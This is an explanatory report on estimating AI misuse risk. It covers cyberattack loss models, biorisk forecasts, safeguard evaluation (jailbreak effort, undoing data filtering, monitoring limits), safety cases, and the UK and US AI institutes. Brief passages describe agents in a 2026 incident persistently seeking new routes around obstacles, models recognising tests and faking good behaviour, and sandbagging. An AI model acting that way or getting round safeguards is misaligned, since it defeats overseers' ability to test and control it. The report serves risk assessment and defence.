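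About 41% of the runs exceed $100 million. The simulation varies the experts' estimates but leaves out luck, so 41% is the chance that the long-run average loss is above that level, not the chance that next year's losses will be.

The increase is less uncertain than the total. If the number of groups and the loss per success are the same with and without AI, errors in them cancel when we divide one total by the other. If we treat the other baseline figures as known, the 3.6-fold rise has a 90% range of about 2 to 6.6, while the top of the range for the total is more than seven times the bottom. The NRC let its staff use rough estimates to compare designs for the same reason.

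SaferAI fits different curves from the ones in this example. It uses beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities. For quantities such as attempts it uses the PERT distribution, whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A curve that runs from 4 to 14 attempts and peaks at 6 has a mean of 7, because it extends further above the peak than below it. SaferAI takes all the inputs for each run from one expert chosen at random. An expert who is pessimistic about every stage therefore produces some very high totals, most of which would disappear if each run mixed the experts' answers.

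### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI published its results mainly as comparisons with the baseline:

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected loss with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | An amateur | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Theft and sale of passwords | One to three criminals | Higher |
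| Flooding a service with traffic | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small firm | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | A leading hacking institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major electricity company | A leading hacking institution | Higher |
| Espionage against a defence contractor | The top unit of a leading state | Lower |

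Modeled losses are significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. AISI's 2026 results suggest that the best models are well past the late-2025 level, so these higher estimates may now be more relevant.

The number of attackers, the success rate and the damage each contributed most to the increases in some scenarios and little in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. These results support SaferAI's objection that capability thresholds leave out part of the risk.

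Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small firm. For the other eight, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as each of five imaginary security experts. Murray and colleagues compared the two sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

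The AI also sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense when that model can solve all the easier ones too. The two falls in the table are also suspect. The AI's explanation was that the tools of the time could mislead skilled hackers and slow them down, which is plausible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes, so the falls come partly from the method.

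SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful, but eight of the nine scenarios depend on an estimator that was much more conservative than people the only time the two were directly compared. The people may have been wrong, since evidence from biology suggests that experts can expect too much of AI.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

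Nobody has usable statistics on AI-assisted biological attacks, so researchers have asked experts and forecasters to estimate the probability of harm more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute published the largest such study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, most with doctorates, and 22 leading general forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

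In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. General forecasters gave similar answers. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA could remove most of the increase.

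Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) covers a narrower danger, an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Its simple model combines past cases with expert estimates. Righetti concludes that the annual chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and a study found that it also helped significantly with the other stages of an attack. He equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. An increase of half a percentage point leads to that many expected deaths only if the average epidemic kills about two million people, so the result depends as much on the assumed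 size of the epidemic as on anything a laboratory trial could measure.

The Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory gave forecasters a rare chance to check their judgment. Before its results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three central tasks:

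| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, although the groups were too small for the differences to be statistically significant. The trial is less decisive about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, since the ratio of about 2.25 implied by the overall median forecasts is within the trial's margin of error.

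In these two studies, experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a hard virology test, then overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. They need to judge both correctly to estimate risk from a test score.

Learning the result changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed considerably after people saw the result and each other's forecasts, which may be because they were better informed or because they copied one another.

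The first survey's median was 0.3%, even though AI had already matched the top virologists by then, which should have raised the risk to 1.5% according to the 2025 panel. The surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so they don't contradict each other outright. But the gap suggests that people's answers to "what if AI could do this?" may not match what they believe once it can.

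### Broad bands and attackers' costs

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues against aiming for precise probabilities when there is so little history. Its framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use, but assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. They work systematically through a model's abilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings let it do, record every assumption, and collect the results in a report card.

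To estimate likelihood, they suggest multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. With invented values of 1, 0.01 and 0.05, the result would be 1 in 2,000, which the assessor would report as a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Bands make it difficult to claim more precision than the evidence supports, but they can also hide important changes. In the ransomware example, $24 million and $86.4 million would both fall in a band from $10 million to $100 million, so a 3.6-fold rise in losses would not change the reported band.

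Another approach measures the resources an attack requires. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Mikel Rodriguez, Raluca Ada Popa and others, which draws on more than 12,000 real incidents in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. Experts identify the stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and the researchers measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for those stages.

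Testers can measure savings of time or money more directly than a criminal's chance of success. A cost model doesn't measure the resulting harm, but its output can be an input to a model that does. Suppose a ransomware attempt costs $60,000, half of it spent on finding a way in, and AI cuts that half to $10,000 (invented figures). Each attempt now costs $40,000, so a group with $240,000 a year can afford six attempts instead of four. SaferAI regards the two approaches as complementary but prefers probabilities, because they apply to more kinds of risk and don't require converting time, money and knowledge into a common unit.

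### Where the estimates can go wrong

The ransomware simulation assumed that the errors in different inputs were independent. If the errors were all in the same direction, the 90% range would widen from $32–236 million to about $8–949 million, with the best guesses unchanged. A shared cause could easily produce such errors. For example, if a test failed to draw out the model's full ability, the estimates for every stage would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a fuller network, the chance of such a failure would matter more than any other input.

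Inputs can also affect each other. A higher success rate makes an attack more profitable, which can attract more criminals. If the higher rate in the ransomware example drew in another 50 groups, the expected loss would be $129.6 million rather than $86.4 million. Victims also improve their defences in response, which would reduce the loss. SaferAI holds defences constant in its models, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

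An expert who estimates the total loss directly could take such reactions into account, but others would struggle to check the reasoning. A model with separate inputs lets people see exactly where they disagree, but they may all agree on the inputs and overlook a factor that isn't among them. Asking one panel for the inputs and another for the total would show how much such omissions affect the estimate.

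Averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose, using invented figures, that 999 of 1,000 successful attacks cost about $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $2 million, as in the ransomware example, and half of it comes from the one huge loss. With 12 successful attacks a year, a loss that large would happen about once in 83 years. Ten years of records would probably not include one, so an analyst relying on them would underestimate the expected harm by about half. SaferAI's experts give ranges for the average, which SaferAI admits probably understates the risk when extreme losses matter. It recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

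Multiplying a baseline does not work for new kinds of attack. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and analysts would have to guess the number of attacks outright. The choice of scenarios also favours attacks that have happened before. SaferAI defends this for a forecast of the next 12 months, but that defence is weaker when models improve as quickly as they have in 2026.

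Even the baseline is uncertain, because hackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that one attack can spread through connected systems, and that attackers constantly adapt, which soon makes past data obsolete. Cyber insurers still need figures in money, and many people in the industry are pushing for methods like these.

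### How well the method has been checked

SaferAI tested whether its expert reviewers would notice bad baseline figures. It gave one reviewer a scenario with 12 probabilities, of which it had deliberately falsified three, along with the reasons for them:

| Stage | Original best guess | False value | Reviewer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
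| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

All three comments point towards the original value. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks, but this is too generous. SaferAI had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, two of his three objections were mild, and the paper doesn't report his comments on the other nine probabilities. If he had objected to six of the 12 at random, he would still have had a 9% chance of catching all three false ones. The exercise also tested only one reviewer, and only on baseline figures. It shows that an expert who is looking for errors can notice large ones, but not that the original figures were right or that anyone can estimate the effect of AI.

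SaferAI also checked its AI estimator for consistency by giving it scores from Cybench and BountyBench for the same models. The resulting estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This suggests the estimator is stable, but SaferAI accepts that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Only predictions about real events can show whether these estimates are accurate. SaferAI hopes to publish forecasts before the results of new uplift trials, as Parry and colleagues did in biology. Its model of ransomware attacks in which criminals both steal and lock the victim's files also predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to detect a rise that large. If they see none, the model probably needs revising, but the cause of any rise may still be unclear because AI models, criminals' tactics and defences are all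 changing at once.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

SaferAI believes its method could also apply to loss of control, because loss of control also involves an actor, a series of stages and measurable harm. So far it has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and almost every input is harder to estimate for loss of control.

The frequency of harm depends on the model's propensity for harmful actions, which is hard to measure if those actions are rare. In a hypothetical example, suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day and begin a seriously harmful action once in every 10 million tasks. They would begin about 37 such actions a year. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10 million, testers would need about 30 million independent runs without a single harmful action. Even then, a model that recognised the tests might behave differently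 in real use.

The stages are also difficult to list. An engineer can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and cables. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like these, and that further training can change how it makes decisions. A model may also fail in a way that nobody put on the diagram because, unlike a mechanical part, it can search for alternatives. The agents in AISI's July 2026 incident kept looking for new routes when the obvious ones failed.

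Copies of one model may also share faults. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but they still miss 10% if they are copies of the same model and miss the same actions.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes loss-of-control scenarios as unprecedented by definition. The worst outcomes could do so much damage that they dominate the average, and their probability is also the hardest to estimate. An analyst can still put a number on each stage of a scenario, but the honest range might run from negligible to intolerable. Listing the stages is still useful because it shows which safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm, and testers can try to break those safeguards.

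## Measuring how much safeguards reduce the risk

In the ransomware example, a model without safeguards added $62.4 million a year (an invented figure) to expected losses. Developers rarely release their leading models without safeguards. Testers can measure fairly well how hard a safeguard is to defeat. They know much less about what attackers do after a safeguard stops them, which can affect the final estimate more.

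### Where safeguards act

A developer can intervene at several points, from the choice of training data to the response after something has gone wrong:

| Safeguard | How it works | What testers can measure | What a good result leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer removes dangerous material before training | Loss of ability on dangerous topics and on harmless ones | That nobody can cheaply teach the model what it missed |
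| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Share of harmful requests refused, and of harmless ones refused by mistake | That the model will refuse requests unlike those in the test |
| Input and output filters | Smaller models block harmful requests and answers | Share stopped, false alarms, effort needed to get past | That nobody will find a weakness later |
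| Access rules | The developer checks customers' identities or reserves some abilities for vetted users | Effort needed to get an account dishonestly | That vetted users are honest and others can't get equal help elsewhere |
| Monitoring of use | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns across many requests | Share of planted cases found, false alarms, time to detection | That misuse nobody noticed is rare |
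| Incident response | The developer bans accounts, fixes weaknesses or withdraws the model | Time from detection to fix | That nobody did harm in the meantime |

The share of harmful requests stopped is simple to report but easy to misread. If a filter stops 95% of them, someone who makes 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and a ban can cut them off, so the effort an attacker needs is usually a better measure than the share stopped.

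A filter's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a developer whose filter blocks too many harmless requests will be tempted to loosen it. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of these but also blocks one in every 1,000 harmless requests (invented figures). It then blocks about 10,000 harmless requests a day, and fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful. Staff who spent five minutes reviewing each blocked request would need more than 800 hours a day.

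### How much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard

A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them. For its Trends Report, AISI timed experts looking for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes for the older system, because they could still use a publicly known weakness. The newer one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

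This is progress, but it was measured on only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Seven hours is also only the time needed to find an attack. If the finder shares it, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

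Protection was also uneven. Some recent systems were vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks, and a system with strong protection against biological misuse was often much easier to defeat on other subjects. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks resistance depends mainly on how much effort developers put into their defences.

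In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, hours of expert time become a poorer measure of a safeguard's strength, and testers also need to record the computing cost and the number of suspicious requests a developer could have noticed.

Other models have had weak safeguards. In the joint test of Kimi K3 in July, CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The research institute RAND tested several open-weight models for biological risk. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the head of that work calls removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and that the risk across all the steps is very hard to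 test.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without filters, and the developer can't ban them, fix weaknesses in their copies or take the copies back. Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain after release, because it limits what the model learns.

Filtering a model's training data reduces its dangerous knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities.

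It is less clear how long the effect lasts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), a study by AISI, Oxford and others, examined models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

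The filter made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little effect on their predictions for other proteins. The unfiltered models became much better at the viral predictions as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models made only 36% of that gain (95% interval 13–60%), but 99% of the equivalent gain on other proteins (96–103%). The filter's effect on viral predictions therefore grew with model size.

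But when the researchers trained the filtered models further on the material they had removed, almost all the lost performance came back. The computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. That cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

The $80 doesn't include finding suitable data, although most protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original version, which probably made filtering look less effective than it would be after full training. They also measured the models' skill with viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm, and there is no accepted way to estimate one from the other.

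Results for other models are similar when expressed as costs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on biological threats. That is far more than most open-weight safeguards withstand, but Maiwald and colleagues calculate that such a run costs less than $100 if the data is ready. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) describe taking less than an hour on one processor to restore an ability that data filtering had removed from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

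At these prices, skill and data are bigger obstacles than money. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. One of their results supports controlling the data. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models performed worse mainly on those families, so they had learned little about them from the rest of the data.

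Controlling access to a model works only if outsiders can't rebuild it. AISI has started to test this by asking coding agents to re-create published biological tools from limited information.

### Watching a model after release

Tests before release can't cover everything that users will try. Monitoring should catch some of what the tests missed, but its results are harder to interpret than a test score. Suppose monitors find 40 real cases of misuse in a month, and 80% of the fake cases that testers plant. If the real cases are as easy to spot as the fake ones, there were about 50 in all, but if real attackers hide better and the monitors catch only 20% of their misuse, there were about 200.

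Time to detection and time to fix need to be measured separately. In AISI's incident of July 2026, detection took three days and the response took at most an hour. In such a case, a developer that reported only its response time would look excellent despite the three-day delay in detection.

Few organisations agree on how to do any of this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, set out what CAISI learned from three workshops and 87 papers. The document, numbered AI 800-4, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI. It divides monitoring into six kinds, according to whether a system:

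- still works as intended
- provides a consistent service
- deals with people openly and well
- resists attacks and misuse
- follows the rules
- has good effects on a large scale

For all six kinds, Rao and colleagues found no trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure, or what to do when they found an anomaly. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A count of reported incidents may therefore rise because journalists are paying more attention.

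A developer may not know how people use its model inside another company's product unless that company monitors the use and shares what it learns. Detailed logs would help, but they can expose users' private information, and contracts or privacy law may prevent companies from sharing them. Human reviewers also struggle to keep up as the number of users grows.

These findings are mostly practitioners' opinions. They suggest that detection rates from different companies are rarely comparable, but they don't show how much misuse any monitoring system catches.

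### Residual risk when attackers can switch models

Suppose safeguards deny the model's help to 90% of the ransomware groups. If the blocked groups had no alternative, the added harm would fall by 90%, from $62.4 million to $6.2 million. If half of them switched to an equally able open-weight model, the safeguards would prevent only 45% of the added harm, and about $34.3 million would remain.

| Case (invented figures) | Share of added harm that remains | Added harm a year |
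|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | $62.4 million |
| 90% blocked, nobody switches | 10% | $6.2 million |
| 90% blocked, half of those switch to an equal model | 55% | $34.3 million |
| 99% blocked, half of those switch to an equal model | 50.5% | $31.5 million |
| 90% blocked, half of those switch to a model that adds a third as much harm | 25% | $15.6 million |

The baseline losses without AI were $24 million, so the residual risk in the third row is $58.3 million a year in total. Raising the share of groups blocked from 90% to 99% would be very difficult technically but would save only $2.8 million, because half of the extra groups blocked would also switch.

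The calculation assumes that the blocked groups are typical. If the 10% who get through are the most skilled and account for half of the added harm, $46.8 million remains instead of $34.3 million.

Criminals may not have to wait long for an open-weight model that matches the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the details behind the four-to-seven-month gap AISI reported in July 2026. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older, but AISI has few ranges and regards this comparison as weaker evidence. The open models were also cheaper. A range attempt with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either version of Opus, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

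A later comparison by the research group Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap can vary a lot between tests, though. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts only three months after AISI first saw any model do so, yet CAISI found that it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 software flaws. The leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

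The gap shows when an equal model becomes available but not how many attackers will switch to it, so the 50% in the example remains a guess. Still, the gap suggests that safeguards on a closed model mainly delay harm. If an equal open-weight model appears after six months, 10% of the added harm remains in the first half of the year and 55% in the second. The average over the year is 32.5%, or $20.3 million. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use it to prepare.

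Measures outside the model work whichever model the attacker uses. If faster detection by victims cut every group's chance of success by a quarter, it would reduce the residual risk by $14.6 million, about five times as much as the better filter would. For biological attacks, RAND (2026) recommends nine layered measures, including screening people who order dangerous biological materials and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. It concludes that no single safeguard is enough and that several of the nine lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

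### How a safety case leads to a decision

A safety case combines a developer's limit, its risk estimate and the evidence about its safeguards into one argument. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a worked example, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the full version. The example concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. In it, a novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt takes more than two weeks.

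The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

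Most of the work goes into supporting the claim about safeguards and procedures. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the route. The developer then pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain useful answers. It scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards) and plots how long each red team member took to get a given number of requests answered.

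Bans need a separate test, because red-team members who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test they keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and that time determines the size of the penalty.

The developer then calculates the added risk by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the harm per success and the rise in the chance of success. Safeguards limit that rise by slowing attackers down. If an attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r answers, getting them takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Attackers who give up sooner don't get the full benefit of the assistant.

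As an example with invented figures, suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success does $50 million of harm. An attacker has a 1% chance of success without the assistant and an 8% chance with 150 answers from it. Fewer answers don't help. Without safeguards, getting 150 answers takes 30 days at five a day, and every attacker is willing to work that long. The assistant therefore adds 10 × $50 million × 7% = $35 million of expected harm a year. Now suppose safeguards add another 60 days, and only 40% of attackers will carry on for the full 90. The rest are left with a 1% chance, so the average chance of success is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 1% = 3.8%. The added harm falls to 10 × $50 million × 2.8% = $14 million a year.

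With a limit of $20 million a year, a developer could decide as follows:

| Added risk with safeguards (invented figures) | Decision |
|---|---|
| $14 million, plausible range $7–18 million | Release and keep testing |
| $14 million, plausible range $5–40 million for the public but below $20 million for vetted users | Restrict to vetted users until the evidence or the safeguards improve |
| Plausible range $25–60 million, even for vetted users | Withhold |

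The decision may need to change after release, because far more people will then be looking for weaknesses. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer therefore keeps a red team working throughout deployment and corrects any dangerous change within a month, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stopped working altogether. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers needed time to finish their projects.

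### Where the argument tends to break

A month is far too long if an attacker needs only a few answers or can finish in a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. The argument also gets weaker when there are many routes to harm, as in hacking, because no set of test requests can represent them all. For such cases, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, reasoning that someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

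The calculation assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that the number of attempts stays fixed. A model that encourages more people to try would violate both assumptions. Many other inputs rest on expert assessment, and experts' forecasts about AI and biology have proved unreliable. A developer can choose cautious values, but doubling each of five inputs that are multiplied together raises the estimate 32-fold, and the safety case may then block a model whose risk is well within the limit.

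Some of the evidence is also out of date. The 2025 example assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because models did not then seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. Models have since become good at recognising tests. This weakens a case about misuse, where the model has no obvious reason to help a would-be attacker, less than it would weaken one about loss of control.

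The claim that safeguards stay in place depends on nobody stealing the model. The example offers little evidence for this beyond the judgment that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The claim fails once an open-weight model is released, so its developer would have to argue that the model is safe without them.

The public can face more harm than a sound safety case suggests, because Clymer and colleagues limit only the risk a developer's model adds. That added risk is small if an equally able open-weight model is already available. The developer could then truthfully claim to be below its limit while the ransomware groups that switched kept causing $28.1 million of added harm a year.

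## How the British and American institutes are set up

Developers write their own safety cases and run most of their own tests. Britain and the United States have each set up a government body (AISI and CAISI, respectively) that can check some of this work. Neither body can force a company to do anything, but AISI has several times CAISI's funding and much more freedom to publish.

### Two short histories

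The British government started a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the institute's present name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department.

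Kyle also gave AISI a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. In his letter, he still allowed that the danger could come from the models themselves, although the word "security" suggests a concern with hostile people. AISI's later work on cheating and sandbagging deals with this danger from models.

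In the United States, the Biden administration announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI.

CAISI has since been given a third name. In late September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By mid-October, CAISI was issuing guidance as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nearly all its published work carries the older names.

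| Choice | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Study the most serious risks from AI | Test models for national security risks, develop voluntary standards and support American AI |
| Legal footing | No statutory powers | No statutory powers; Congress has considered bills |
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, within the Department of Commerce |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
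| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with no permanent director since July 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Secure work | With the defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre | Classified testing, and a taskforce of security agencies |
| Publication | Extensive | Restricted by the White House since June 2026 |

### The mandate

In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI win adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The first two promote the industry whose products CAISI tests.

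Companies may cooperate more readily with an office that also helps them, and CAISI is their main point of contact in the federal government for testing. But CAISI also has orders to spread American AI, so a finding that delayed an American model would be awkward for it. AISI's mandate has no such conflict, but its parent department's does, because the department also promotes the use of AI across the British economy.

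The mandate also affects which models an institute examines. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to evaluate leading Chinese models, including for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI's programme includes what it calls "rapid-fire" evaluation of these models. AISI was slower to assess them. According to a former State Department official writing in Just Security, the first Chinese model it assessed on its own was Kimi K3. That assessment came out in July 2026, 17 months after Kyle had told the institute to test models wherever they came from.

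### Legal footing and the host department

In July 2025 a member of the British parliament asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister promised none and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That could work well for a bank's chatbot, which the bank's regulator can examine, but it doesn't obviously give any regulator the job of examining a frontier model before its release.

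An institute without legal powers depends on people choosing to listen to it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, finds that AISI has more influence across its government than CAISI does. AISI feeds its findings into regulators' work, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the Commerce Department blocked access to them in June, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision.

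CAISI benefits from being part of NIST, which specializes in measurement and, as a civilian agency, can share findings with outside researchers more easily than an intelligence service can. Critics object that NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the departments of War or State.

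Officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials quoted in November in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics worry that the administration could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

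CAISI's place inside NIST gave it little protection, because no statute sets out CAISI's duties. The administration could change its name, head and reporting line without asking Congress. AISI is just as exposed in principle, since Kyle changed its name and remit in a conference speech and informed the committee afterwards. British ministers have so far made much less disruptive use of that freedom.

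### Money and staff

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mainly because they count different things. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, which is the money from Congress. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan that is spread over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Without another loan, CAISI's budget would fall back to $10 million a year once this one runs out. Totals for all of NIST's work on AI are larger still because they include the research and standards programmes of a separate NIST laboratory.

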